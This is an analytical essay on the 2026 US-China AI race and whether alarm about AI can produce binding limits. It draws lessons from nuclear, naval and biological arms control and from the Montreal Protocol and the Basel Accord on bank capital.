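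The race is not the only cause of the new chip rules. Washington issued them after a scandal over allegations of chip smuggling and an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese agent. China did not retaliate immediately, and on 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on minerals used in chips and military equipment. The wish to preserve a trade truce may be doing more than fear of AI to keep the two governments talking.

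### Has alarm started to break the loop?

An optimist can point to a change in American policy. In early 2025 the Trump administration had little interest in discussing AI with China, but by the end of 2026 it had agreed to a regular dialogue, an incident channel and a pledge on military AI. New chip restrictions did not stop the November summit. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited by Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

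Support for stricter rules has grown among some other politicians. In late November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. According to VOA, she was responding to an essay in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of AI.

A pessimist would reply that none of the agreements requires anyone to delay a model. Trump said in Shenzhen that "we have to be careful" with superintelligence, but he also opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it. The White House has given signatories of its voluntary accord until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, but the accord does not limit how fast they develop models.

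The simple model hides this problem because it treats all governance as equally good at slowing the race. Suppose that alarm is strong, with *c* at 0.7, but the rules it produces slow the race by only 0.1 per point instead of 0.8. The multiplier is then

1 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 1.49

which is much closer to the 1.67 without any alarm than to the 0.86 that alarm would produce if its rules were as effective as the ones that racing weakens. Frightened governments can hold many meetings and sign many pledges without doing much to the loop.

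The pessimistic reading fits the evidence better so far. Governments have mostly responded to the accidents with measures that required little of them, while the United States has kept trying to widen its lead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. But the dialogue is only a few months old, and it would be unreasonable to expect a treaty by December. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

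### What would settle it

A government could show that it takes the incident channel seriously by reporting an embarrassing accident it could have hidden. This is more likely if the rules are specific. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, says the two sides need to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). A written text that answered those questions, unlike another oral pledge, would support the optimists' view.

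A rule that delayed a release would be better evidence. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If both governments imposed such duties, and a leading company missed a launch date because of them, alarm would have delayed a release as well as prompting talks.

The hardest test would come after a rival's advance. Suppose Washington adopts a strict testing rule and a Chinese developer then closes most of the gap with American developers. If the rule survives, alarm is probably at least as strong as competitive pressure. If Congress or the president drops it and cites China, competitive pressure is stronger. A rule that survives a month after an accident may not survive a year later, when fewer people remember why they wanted it.

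Researchers would still have to find out whether the rule affected the race. They could compare how quickly developers released models, and how much computing power they used for capability research, before and after the rule took effect. They could then look for the same changes among developers the rule didn't cover. If both groups slowed equally, the cause was probably something else, such as a chip shortage or an accident that frightened the whole industry.

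## Nuclear, naval and biological arms races

The AI race is too recent for anyone to know how it will end, but older arms races are over, and historians have read many of their records. The table compares six agreements from those races, including one that never took effect.

| Agreement | What a cheat could gain | What rivals could observe | Whom it bound | What a breach would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
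| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Control of a region's seas | Battleships under construction | Five navies | No set penalty |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (never adopted) | A secret atomic arsenal | Very little inside the Soviet Union | Every state, if adopted | Punishment that no state could veto |
| Test ban, 1963 | Better warheads | Tests in the air, under water and in space | Most states, but not France or China | No set penalty, but rivals could resume testing |
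| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | A first bomb | Declared nuclear sites | Nearly all states, though five could keep their bombs | Referral to the UN Security Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A secret weapon | Almost nothing | Most states | A complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Missiles that could hit Europe within minutes | Missile bases and some factories | The United States and the Soviet Union | The other side could withdraw |

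### Racing a rival that had stopped

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that all five major powers of the Second World War tried to develop an atomic bomb. Only the American programme grew very large. It spent about $15 million in its first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three, and at its peak it employed one American in a thousand. Many of its leading scientists wanted the bomb because they feared Hitler would get it first.

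*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) recounts that in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. His advisers expected a bomb to take three to four years, which was too long to affect the war. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, wasn't convinced, because failing to find a German bomb project did not prove that none existed.

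Better evidence came in November 1944, when an American team captured German documents in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the team's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, calling them "irrefutable" proof that Germany had no atomic weapons. The first American test was still eight months away, and the project continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos weapons laboratory because the German threat had disappeared. By then the American government wanted the bomb for the war against Japan.

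The Bulletin argues that better intelligence about the German bomb program in 1942 could have delayed nuclear weapons and left Soviet spies with less to steal. It also accepts that the scientists were right to push for a bomb given what they knew. American and German research was at a similar stage in 1942, and wrongly assuming that Hitler had stopped pursuing a bomb could have been disastrous. By the end of 1944, fear of a German bomb was no longer a good reason to hurry, but the project had other purposes by then.

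The same could happen with AI. Even if Americans became convinced that China was not racing towards superintelligence, American developers would still have other reasons to hurry.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. American officials began to fear a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. A CIA history (1975) attributes the dispute over Soviet missiles to "an information gap of major proportions".

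US forecasts of the Soviet missile force were far too high. In late 1957 the CIA projected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960 and the US Air Force projected 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. By early 1960 the CIA had cut its forecast for the end of that year to 36, but the actual number was two. The United States also had an operational ICBM four months before the Soviet Union did.

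American intelligence eventually corrected the estimates using spies, intercepted communications and photographs from aircraft and satellites. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces an intelligence estimate from that September with a "sharp downward revision" of Soviet ICBM strength. The same estimate, however, reported strong support for the earlier figures on medium-range missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, who advised the government on nuclear war, later wrote that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs in 1961 and the United States about forty.

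The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the original estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". The Bulletin is more critical and notes that officials sidelined dissent from the Army and Navy. The highest forecast came from the Air Force, which would operate the new American ICBMs and stood to gain from a large Soviet threat.

Correcting the mistake did not end the race. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s. The Soviet Union faced a real missile gap, and many historians think this was one reason its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

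A mistake this large about released AI models is unlikely, because anyone can test them. Unreleased models are harder to judge. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show how capable the model inside it is. The AI researcher Missy Cummings, quoted in the Bulletin, warns that AI advances are fairly easy to fake, and that other countries might spend heavily trying to match an ability that doesn't exist.

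### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs if every other country accepted strict controls. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, had proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear plants. The committee did not think inspections alone would be enough.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Baruch made it tougher. He wanted swift punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto, and he wanted the plan to begin with a survey of Soviet nuclear resources. The United States would guarantee the elimination of its own stockpile only once the new authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a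 bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out how to enforce the ban. The Soviet Union would keep its veto, and each country would punish violations under its own laws.

Whether inspection or disarmament came first, one side would be at risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium and nuclear facilities while the United States was still making bombs. The United States could then leave the agreement with a list of targets. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its arsenal without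 knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building one.

Dividing an exchange into small steps can reduce this risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that a completed agreement is worth 10 to each side, but that the United States could gain 12 by taking the survey and keeping its bombs. If both sides made their concessions in six equal steps, the United States would gain only 2 by leaving after the first Soviet step, and it would lose an agreement worth 10. But small steps were hard to arrange in 1946, because the Soviet Union had no bombs to trade for American ones.

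The veto got more attention than the order of the steps but mattered less. Wallace and other critics pointed out that if a great power broke the agreement, the others could respond as they liked, even with war, whether or not the violator had a veto. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and since the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, it went no further.

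A better sequence of steps would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses documents from Stalin's files to show that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies. He had already started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he wanted to deny the United States any political advantage, so the approval may not have been a real concession. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

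The American government wasn't eager to compromise either. Many officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and thought it gave them diplomatic leverage. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that they never considered concessions on the overall proposal. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that even a better-designed plan faced enough separate obstacles to defeat it. For example, inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed Soviet facilities to attack.

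The Acheson committee's plan also depended on "denaturing", a way of treating uranium and plutonium so that they could fuel power stations but not easily be used in bombs. Other scientists soon criticised the idea as impractical, and it never worked. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if it relied on an untested method of monitoring chips.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that China would distrust an AI agreement that preserved an American lead. Jake Sullivan gave a similar explanation for the failure of the 2024 AI talks in Geneva.

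A deal on AI would be easier in one respect than a deal on nuclear weapons was in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. China already has capable models, so it and the United States could give up similar things in stages.

### What made the later treaties possible

By the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. Khrushchev removed the missiles after President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

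The Cuban missile crisis frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct communications link between them. The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in 2026 resembles it. That August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

But the crisis was only one cause of the test ban. Negotiations had started in 1958, and the public was already worried about radioactive fallout. The crisis also didn't settle the main dispute, over inspections to check for underground tests. The Soviet Union offered two or three a year, while the United States wanted at least seven. The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, so that each side could monitor the other from outside its territory.

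This made the treaty possible, but also much weaker. Testing moved underground, and both superpowers carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing. The treaty that alarm had produced greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of new weapons. France and China refused to sign and went on to test in the atmosphere.

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty was easier for the superpowers to accept because it mainly restricted other countries. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons. Other members promised not to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear materials. In return, they received access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate about ending the arms race.

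Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this agreement became possible because the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany was a large part of the Soviet interest. The Cuban Missile Crisis may have helped by showing how dangerous nuclear weapons were, but the treaty came almost six years later and required few sacrifices from either superpower.

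The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has had some success. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today only nine have them. American security guarantees also helped by reducing the demand for bombs. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq, while a member, hid a weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

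A similar treaty on AI might keep the most dangerous models away from other countries, but it would not make the United States or China slow down. Boudreaux and colleagues also doubt that the major powers will accept such a treaty until they agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Inspectors visited bases in both countries and kept a permanent watch outside one missile factory in each.

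Competition came before this agreement. The Soviet Union began deploying new missiles aimed at Europe in the 1970s, and NATO responded with its own from 1983. Soviet negotiators walked out, but each side now had weapons that the other wanted removed. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted to spend less on the arms race and accepted inspections of a kind that Stalin had refused. The Cuban crisis was 25 years earlier, so it can't explain the timing.

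A complete ban also made cheating easier to prove, because inspectors who found one banned missile didn't need to count the rest. The treaty still collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials also objected that the treaty left China free to build such missiles. A deal between two leading AI powers could come under similar pressure if a third country caught up.

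### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Many researchers use nuclear history as a guide to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) does so because both technologies could cause huge disasters and because AI researchers already know the basic ideas of nuclear deterrence. It accepts that the analogy is imperfect.

The critics whom Hatz reviews point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. A government could ban a missile without affecting ordinary businesses, but banning a capable AI model would also take a tool away from programmers, doctors and scientists.

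Another difference is that governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies now lead AI development. Zaidi and Dafoe expect companies to continue developing AI even if governments hold back. But this difference may matter less if a government is willing to regulate the companies in its territory.

AI secrets also leak faster than nuclear secrets did. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after the first American test. It had help from spies and from an official American report on the bomb project, which the Soviet secret police translated and printed in 30,000 copies. Chinese AI developers stay only months behind American ones, partly by querying released models millions of times, a method nobody could have used to learn to build a bomb.

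AI is also easy to copy. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) says that nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas a model can spread easily once someone releases its weights. It also says that traditional treaties may be too slow for AI.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, consider detection the hardest problem. They place AI in an arms-control "dead zone", where military and civilian systems are often identical and checking one means exposing the other. An AI data centre may serve bank customers in the morning and military planners in the afternoon, so its purpose is harder to identify than that of a missile base.

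Zaidi and Dafoe add that once a country can be sure of retaliating after any attack, a thousand extra nuclear warheads bring it little benefit, so it gives up little by agreeing to a limit. They see no similar point at which a country would have enough AI. A Lowy Institute essay goes further and argues that nuclear deterrence offers no model for AGI, because the first country to get AGI would take everything. That argument holds only if AGI would give that country a decisive strategic advantage, which is far from certain.

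Hatz accepts many of these differences but still defends the comparison. She argues that it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and that the radical plans of 1946 encourage people to take ambitious proposals seriously. Her defence works well for the Baruch Plan, whose problems came from bargaining between unequal rivals and had little to do with uranium. It works less well for the INF Treaty, because inspectors knew exactly what a banned missile looked like.

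### Battleships and fixed ratios

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning or building large new fleets of battleships. Battleships were among the most expensive weapons of their time, and Japan was spending roughly a third of its government budget on its navy. In 1921 the American government invited its rivals to a conference in Washington.

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 capped the total tonnage of each member's battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty also limited new battleships to 35,000 tons each, and its members agreed not to build any for ten years, with some exceptions.

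Battleships suited such a limit because they took years to build in a few well-known shipyards. The treaty provided for no inspectors or penalties, but a country that started an extra battleship could expect its rivals to notice and respond before the ship was finished.

Japan's share was the most difficult part. Japanese planners believed that an attacking fleet needed to be at least 1.5 times as strong as the defending one. With 70 percent of the American tonnage, Japan would face a fleet 1.43 times as large as its own, but with 60 percent, the American fleet would be 1.67 times as large. Japan wanted 70 percent but accepted 60 in return for an American and British promise not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. American codebreakers had read Japan's cables during the conference and knew that Japan would give way.

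Naval competition moved to ships that the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty restricted less. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers, so navies built many close to that size. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the three largest navies. Some countries also cheated on the size limit. In 1936, British staff at Gibraltar found that an Italian cruiser in for repairs was well over it.

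The Washington treaty also encouraged navies to turn unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, which it allowed in limited numbers. Two of the six Japanese carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 had begun as such ships. The treaty had restricted battleships, the weapon admirals valued most in 1922, but carriers proved more important in the next war.

Japanese naval officers had always resented the ratio, and Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931 damaged its relations with the United States and Britain. In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Britain began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the limits expired. Later that year, Japan began building the *Yamato*, whose displacement was almost twice the old limit, and took elaborate measures to hide its size.

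This is one of the better historical examples of rivalry weakening a rule, and of a race speeding up once the rule ended. But Japan's plans for expansion in Asia contributed to both the end of the treaty and the build-up, so the end of the treaty can't explain the whole build-up. Competition was also so expensive in 1921 that it made rivals more willing to accept limits, which counts against a simple version of the loop.

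Battleships earned no revenue, so a government that agreed to build fewer could save money immediately. AI companies don't have the same reason to stop, because they can sell what they build.

Large data centres are AI's closest equivalent to battleships because they are expensive, slow to build and visible from above. But a ratio based on current computing power, which 80,000 Hours estimates at about 16 to 1, would be much harder for China to accept than the 5 to 3 ratio was for Japan.

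Competition would also move to whatever the limit didn't cover. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, after two years a developer could do the equivalent of nine times as much training with the same computing power. A limit on computing power would therefore need regular tightening, whereas the Washington treaty kept its battleship tonnage limits for 14 years.

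### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. Countries may still keep dangerous germs for medicine, defence and other peaceful purposes, so whether a laboratory complies often depends on why it has them and how much it has.

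The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it to. President Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons added little to the country's nuclear arsenal and might give poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. The United States therefore had little to lose from a ban.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no system of inspections, which was common for arms agreements at the time and remained so afterwards. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, but only two major non-nuclear arms agreements with them. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself.

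The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its secret weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the full scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

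Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the American programme was continuing in secret. Inspections might have shown them that they were wrong. But the Soviet military also wanted the weapons for other reasons, so the Soviet programme might have continued anyway.

The American response is an exception to the pattern of weak rules intensifying races. The United States suspected Soviet cheating but did not restart its own offensive biological weapons programme, because it still saw little use for the weapons. A weak rule leads to a race only if the other side thinks the technology is worth having. Governments and companies want advanced AI far more than Nixon wanted biological weapons, so they are less likely to hold back.

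In 1995, members of the convention began negotiating a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain facilities and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch determined cheats and would put biological defence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. Without American support, the negotiations collapsed.

AI developers could make the same argument about trade secrets, but such concerns don't always prevent an agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets international inspectors into private chemical plants, and its rules protect confidential business information. Chemical companies helped design the inspections, while many drug companies opposed the biological protocol.

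Training a frontier model is easier to detect than growing anthrax, because it needs a huge data centre instead of a small laboratory. Once the model exists, finding it becomes more like finding a biological weapon, because someone can copy its weights onto a few storage drives, much as a scientist can carry away a vial and grow more. Inspectors would therefore have a much better chance of finding the model while a developer was still training it.

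## Ozone and bank capital: agreements that overcame competitive pressure

A limit on AI would mostly restrain companies that sell products or services, unlike arms treaties, which restrain governments that buy weapons. In the late 1980s, governments made two agreements that restrained companies. The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Basel Accord set minimum capital requirements for international banks. In both cases, companies had warned that strict rules at home would shift their business to foreign competitors.

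### How the Montreal Protocol works

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, useful chemicals for refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. They also destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Scientists suspected this from 1974, and in 1985 they discovered a startling loss of ozone over Antarctica. The industries at risk were worth more than $350 billion in today's money in the United States alone, according to *Learning from the Montreal Protocol*. Governments still signed a treaty within two years:

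1. Members agreed to freeze their consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut it by 20 percent from 1993 and by half from 1998. Poorer countries could start ten years later.
2. From 1990, members had to ban imports of CFCs from countries outside the treaty. Bans on products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, were to follow.
3. In 1990 members decided to phase out CFCs completely. Rich countries also set up a fund to cover what the change cost poorer ones, and had paid in more than $2.5 billion by 2009, according to Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009).

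"Consumption" means production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes and exports 30 consumes 70. But from 1993 a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members, according to the treaty text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989). If the 30 tonnes went to a non-member, the country's consumption would count as 100.

Twenty-four countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every member of the United Nations later ratified it. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* dates the end of CFCs to 1995 in developed countries and 2010 worldwide.

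### Why staying outside became costly

When only some countries restrict a product, its manufacturers can move to the others. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the trade bans solved this problem and also gave outsiders a reason to join. Members never had to impose the bans, because the threat was enough. Outsiders believed the threat because a ban would have benefited members by keeping their own manufacturers from losing sales to countries without limits.

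An example with invented figures shows how the threat of trade bans grows as more countries join. Suppose eleven identical countries trade CFCs and products containing them. Each trading partner is worth 1 to a country, and cutting CFCs costs a country 4 more than it gains from its own cuts. Without trade bans, every country saves 4 by staying outside the agreement, whatever the others do. The bans stop this trade between members and outsiders. The table leaves out the benefit of other countries' cuts, which a country gets whether or not it joins.

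| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 0 |

A country does better by joining once more than seven others have joined. The bans turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which everyone joining and nobody joining are both Nash equilibria. If payments from the fund lowered the cost of joining from 4 to 2, the tipping point would fall from seven countries to six.

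The difficulty is getting past the tipping point. The protocol could take effect only after at least eleven countries, representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, interpret this minimum as a way of starting with enough members to draw in the rest. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used ratification dates to estimate how governments influenced one another, and Barrett and Dannenberg cite his work as evidence that early members caused others to join.

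India had planned to make and use more CFCs and at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. It joined in 1992, after rich countries had created the fund. By then its export market was shrinking and it had been offered money, so we can't tell from its decision which mattered more.

Barrett and Dannenberg also tested trade threats in a laboratory, where players could vote to make cooperation on trade depend on contributions to a public good. In one version, a single vote was enough to link the two for everyone, but cooperation often broke down. In the other, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it to pass the tipping point. Groups tried the link less often in this second version, but they succeeded more often and did better overall.

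A trade threat is less reliable if outsiders can retaliate, because, as Barrett and Dannenberg show, the prisoner's dilemma is then more likely to remain. Montreal's bans covered only a narrow group of products, so they probably gave outsiders little reason to start a trade war.

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, had no comparable threat. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could bargain for a looser limit in that period or miss the target again. Barrett reports that Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30 percent above its target. Kyoto's goal was also much harder to meet, because cutting greenhouse gases costs far more than replacing CFCs, so we can't tell from its failure how much of Montreal's success came from the trade bans.

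### Substitutes and DuPont

DuPont, an American company and the world's largest maker of CFCs, spent years opposing limits on them. In September 1986, a year before the treaty, it endorsed international limits. In March 1988, after a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was declining well beyond Antarctica, it promised to stop making CFCs.

The science had become more convincing, but DuPont also had commercial reasons to change its mind. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, while European manufacturers kept selling them. By 1986 further American limits looked likely, and an international rule would restrict DuPont's competitors too. The company also expected to be able to make replacements, but these would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal.

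Barrett points out that CFC makers were the companies best placed to sell the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market as it closed the old one. But manufacturers didn't have replacements for every use in 1987, and the treaty helped to produce them. Policy Exchange describes how panels of industry experts advised the treaty's members on which chemicals they could replace. Each new substitute led to another phase-out, so a company that invented one could count on customers for it.

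DuPont changed its position before the treaty existed, so the treaty's trade bans can't have caused the change. Its support made the agreement easier to reach, though the American government was already pressing for one. Large countries needed little coercion. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that the expected benefits of action outweighed the costs for most countries, and that some influential ones had reason to act even on their own. The prospect of substitutes probably explains why the leading countries agreed to deep cuts, while the bans and the fund better explain why almost every other country followed.

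### The regulator's dilemma

A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders would lose before depositors lost anything. More capital makes a bank safer but more expensive to run. Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, imagines two banks with $100 of assets each. One has $5 of capital and the other $2.50. If shareholders of both demand a 50 percent return, the safer bank must earn $2.50 for them and the riskier one only $1.25, so the riskier bank can charge its customers less.

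In the regulator's dilemma, a government that requires its banks to hold more capital makes them safer, but they lose business to rivals from countries with laxer rules. Kapstein writes that governments often responded with "competitive deregulation", loosening their rules to lower their own banks' costs.

The United States faced the dilemma after a debt crisis in Latin America. Its nine largest commercial banks had lent the equivalent of 140 percent of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, which then couldn't repay the loans. Oatley explains in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* that Congress agreed to give the International Monetary Fund $8.4 billion to deal with the crisis, but demanded higher capital requirements for American banks in return. The banks objected that this would help their competitors, particularly the Japanese. Congress therefore tied the higher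 requirements to an international agreement.

In January 1987, American and British regulators jointly proposed a capital standard. They implied that foreign banks might have to meet it to expand in New York and London, the most important centres of international banking. Japanese banks were growing quickly in both cities. By December, twelve industrial countries had agreed on a draft, and the Basel Committee, a group of their banking regulators, completed the accord in July 1988.

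The Basel Accord required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, after weighting each asset for risk. A $100 loan to a business had a weight of 100 percent and needed $8 of capital. A $100 mortgage had a weight of 50 percent and needed $4. A $100 loan to a bank in a rich country needed $1.60, and a loan to that country's government needed none.

Market power can't explain all of the accord's later spread. More than 100 countries wrote it into their own rules, according to the Bank of England's *International Financial Regulation and Stability*. Quillin stresses that no enforcement mechanism or systematic campaign pushed them to do so. Regulators wanted to be seen enforcing the standard, and banks wanted to comply. Meeting a well-known safety standard may have helped a bank win the trust of lenders and customers abroad.

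### An agreement at Japan's expense?

Kapstein attributes the agreement to market pressures, a growing understanding of the risks, and leadership by the United States and Britain. Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue instead, in *Redistributive Cooperation*, that American politicians wanted to satisfy Congress without hurting American banks, and that the agreement was meant to shift income to those banks from Japanese ones. On this view, the agreement offered no joint gain, and Japan accepted it only because the United States used its financial power to take away the option of keeping the old rules.

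If that was the plan, it doesn't seem to have worked. *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) finds that shareholders of Japanese banks gained 31.63 percent from the agreement, while the effects on shareholders elsewhere were not significant. It concludes that Japanese banks kept their price advantage. One reason may be that the final text let banks count 45 percent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings towards part of their capital. Japanese banks owned a lot of shares, and Tokyo's stock market was booming. This concession was worth much less after the market crashed in 1990.

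Oatley and Nabors could still be right about the sponsors' motive, since these results are evidence only of the accord's effects. But safer banks would have benefited Japan too, because the failure of a large bank can spread losses across borders. An agreement can reduce a shared danger even if one side proposed it to hurt a competitor, though it is harder to negotiate if the competitor knows that motive.

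### How banks got around the rule

The accord's risk weights were crude. Banks had to hold as much capital against a loan to a company with an excellent credit rating as against a loan to a heavily indebted start-up, which would pay more interest. Oatley argues that this encouraged banks to choose the riskier loans within each category.

Banks could also bundle their safer loans into securities and sell them to investors. Suppose a bank has $50 million of safe business loans, with expected losses of 0.1 percent, and $50 million of risky ones, with expected losses of 3 percent. It needs $8 million of capital. If it sells the safe loans, it needs only $4 million but keeps 97 percent of the expected losses. Oatley cites a Federal Reserve estimate that securities used in this way amounted to more than a quarter of the total assets of America's ten largest banks.

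Regulators saw the problem but struggled to agree on a solution. German officials delayed publication of new proposals to protect an advantage their banks had under the old rules. American and European governments disagreed over whether banks should use their own risk ratings, which more American than European banks already had. The Basel Committee did not finish replacing the old rules until 2004. Oatley concludes that governments should agree only on broad principles and a system for reviewing one another's rules, and leave the details to each country. That would make the rules quicker to update but give each government more room to favour its own banks.

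### What could play the same role for AI

In both cases, a few large markets made it costly to stay outside the agreement. A government could try the same with AI by letting developers sell models in its territory only if they follow a common rule, much as the EU already does with its AI Act. If the United States and the EU required the same tests before release, an American frontier developer could not easily skip them, because it would have to give up both markets.

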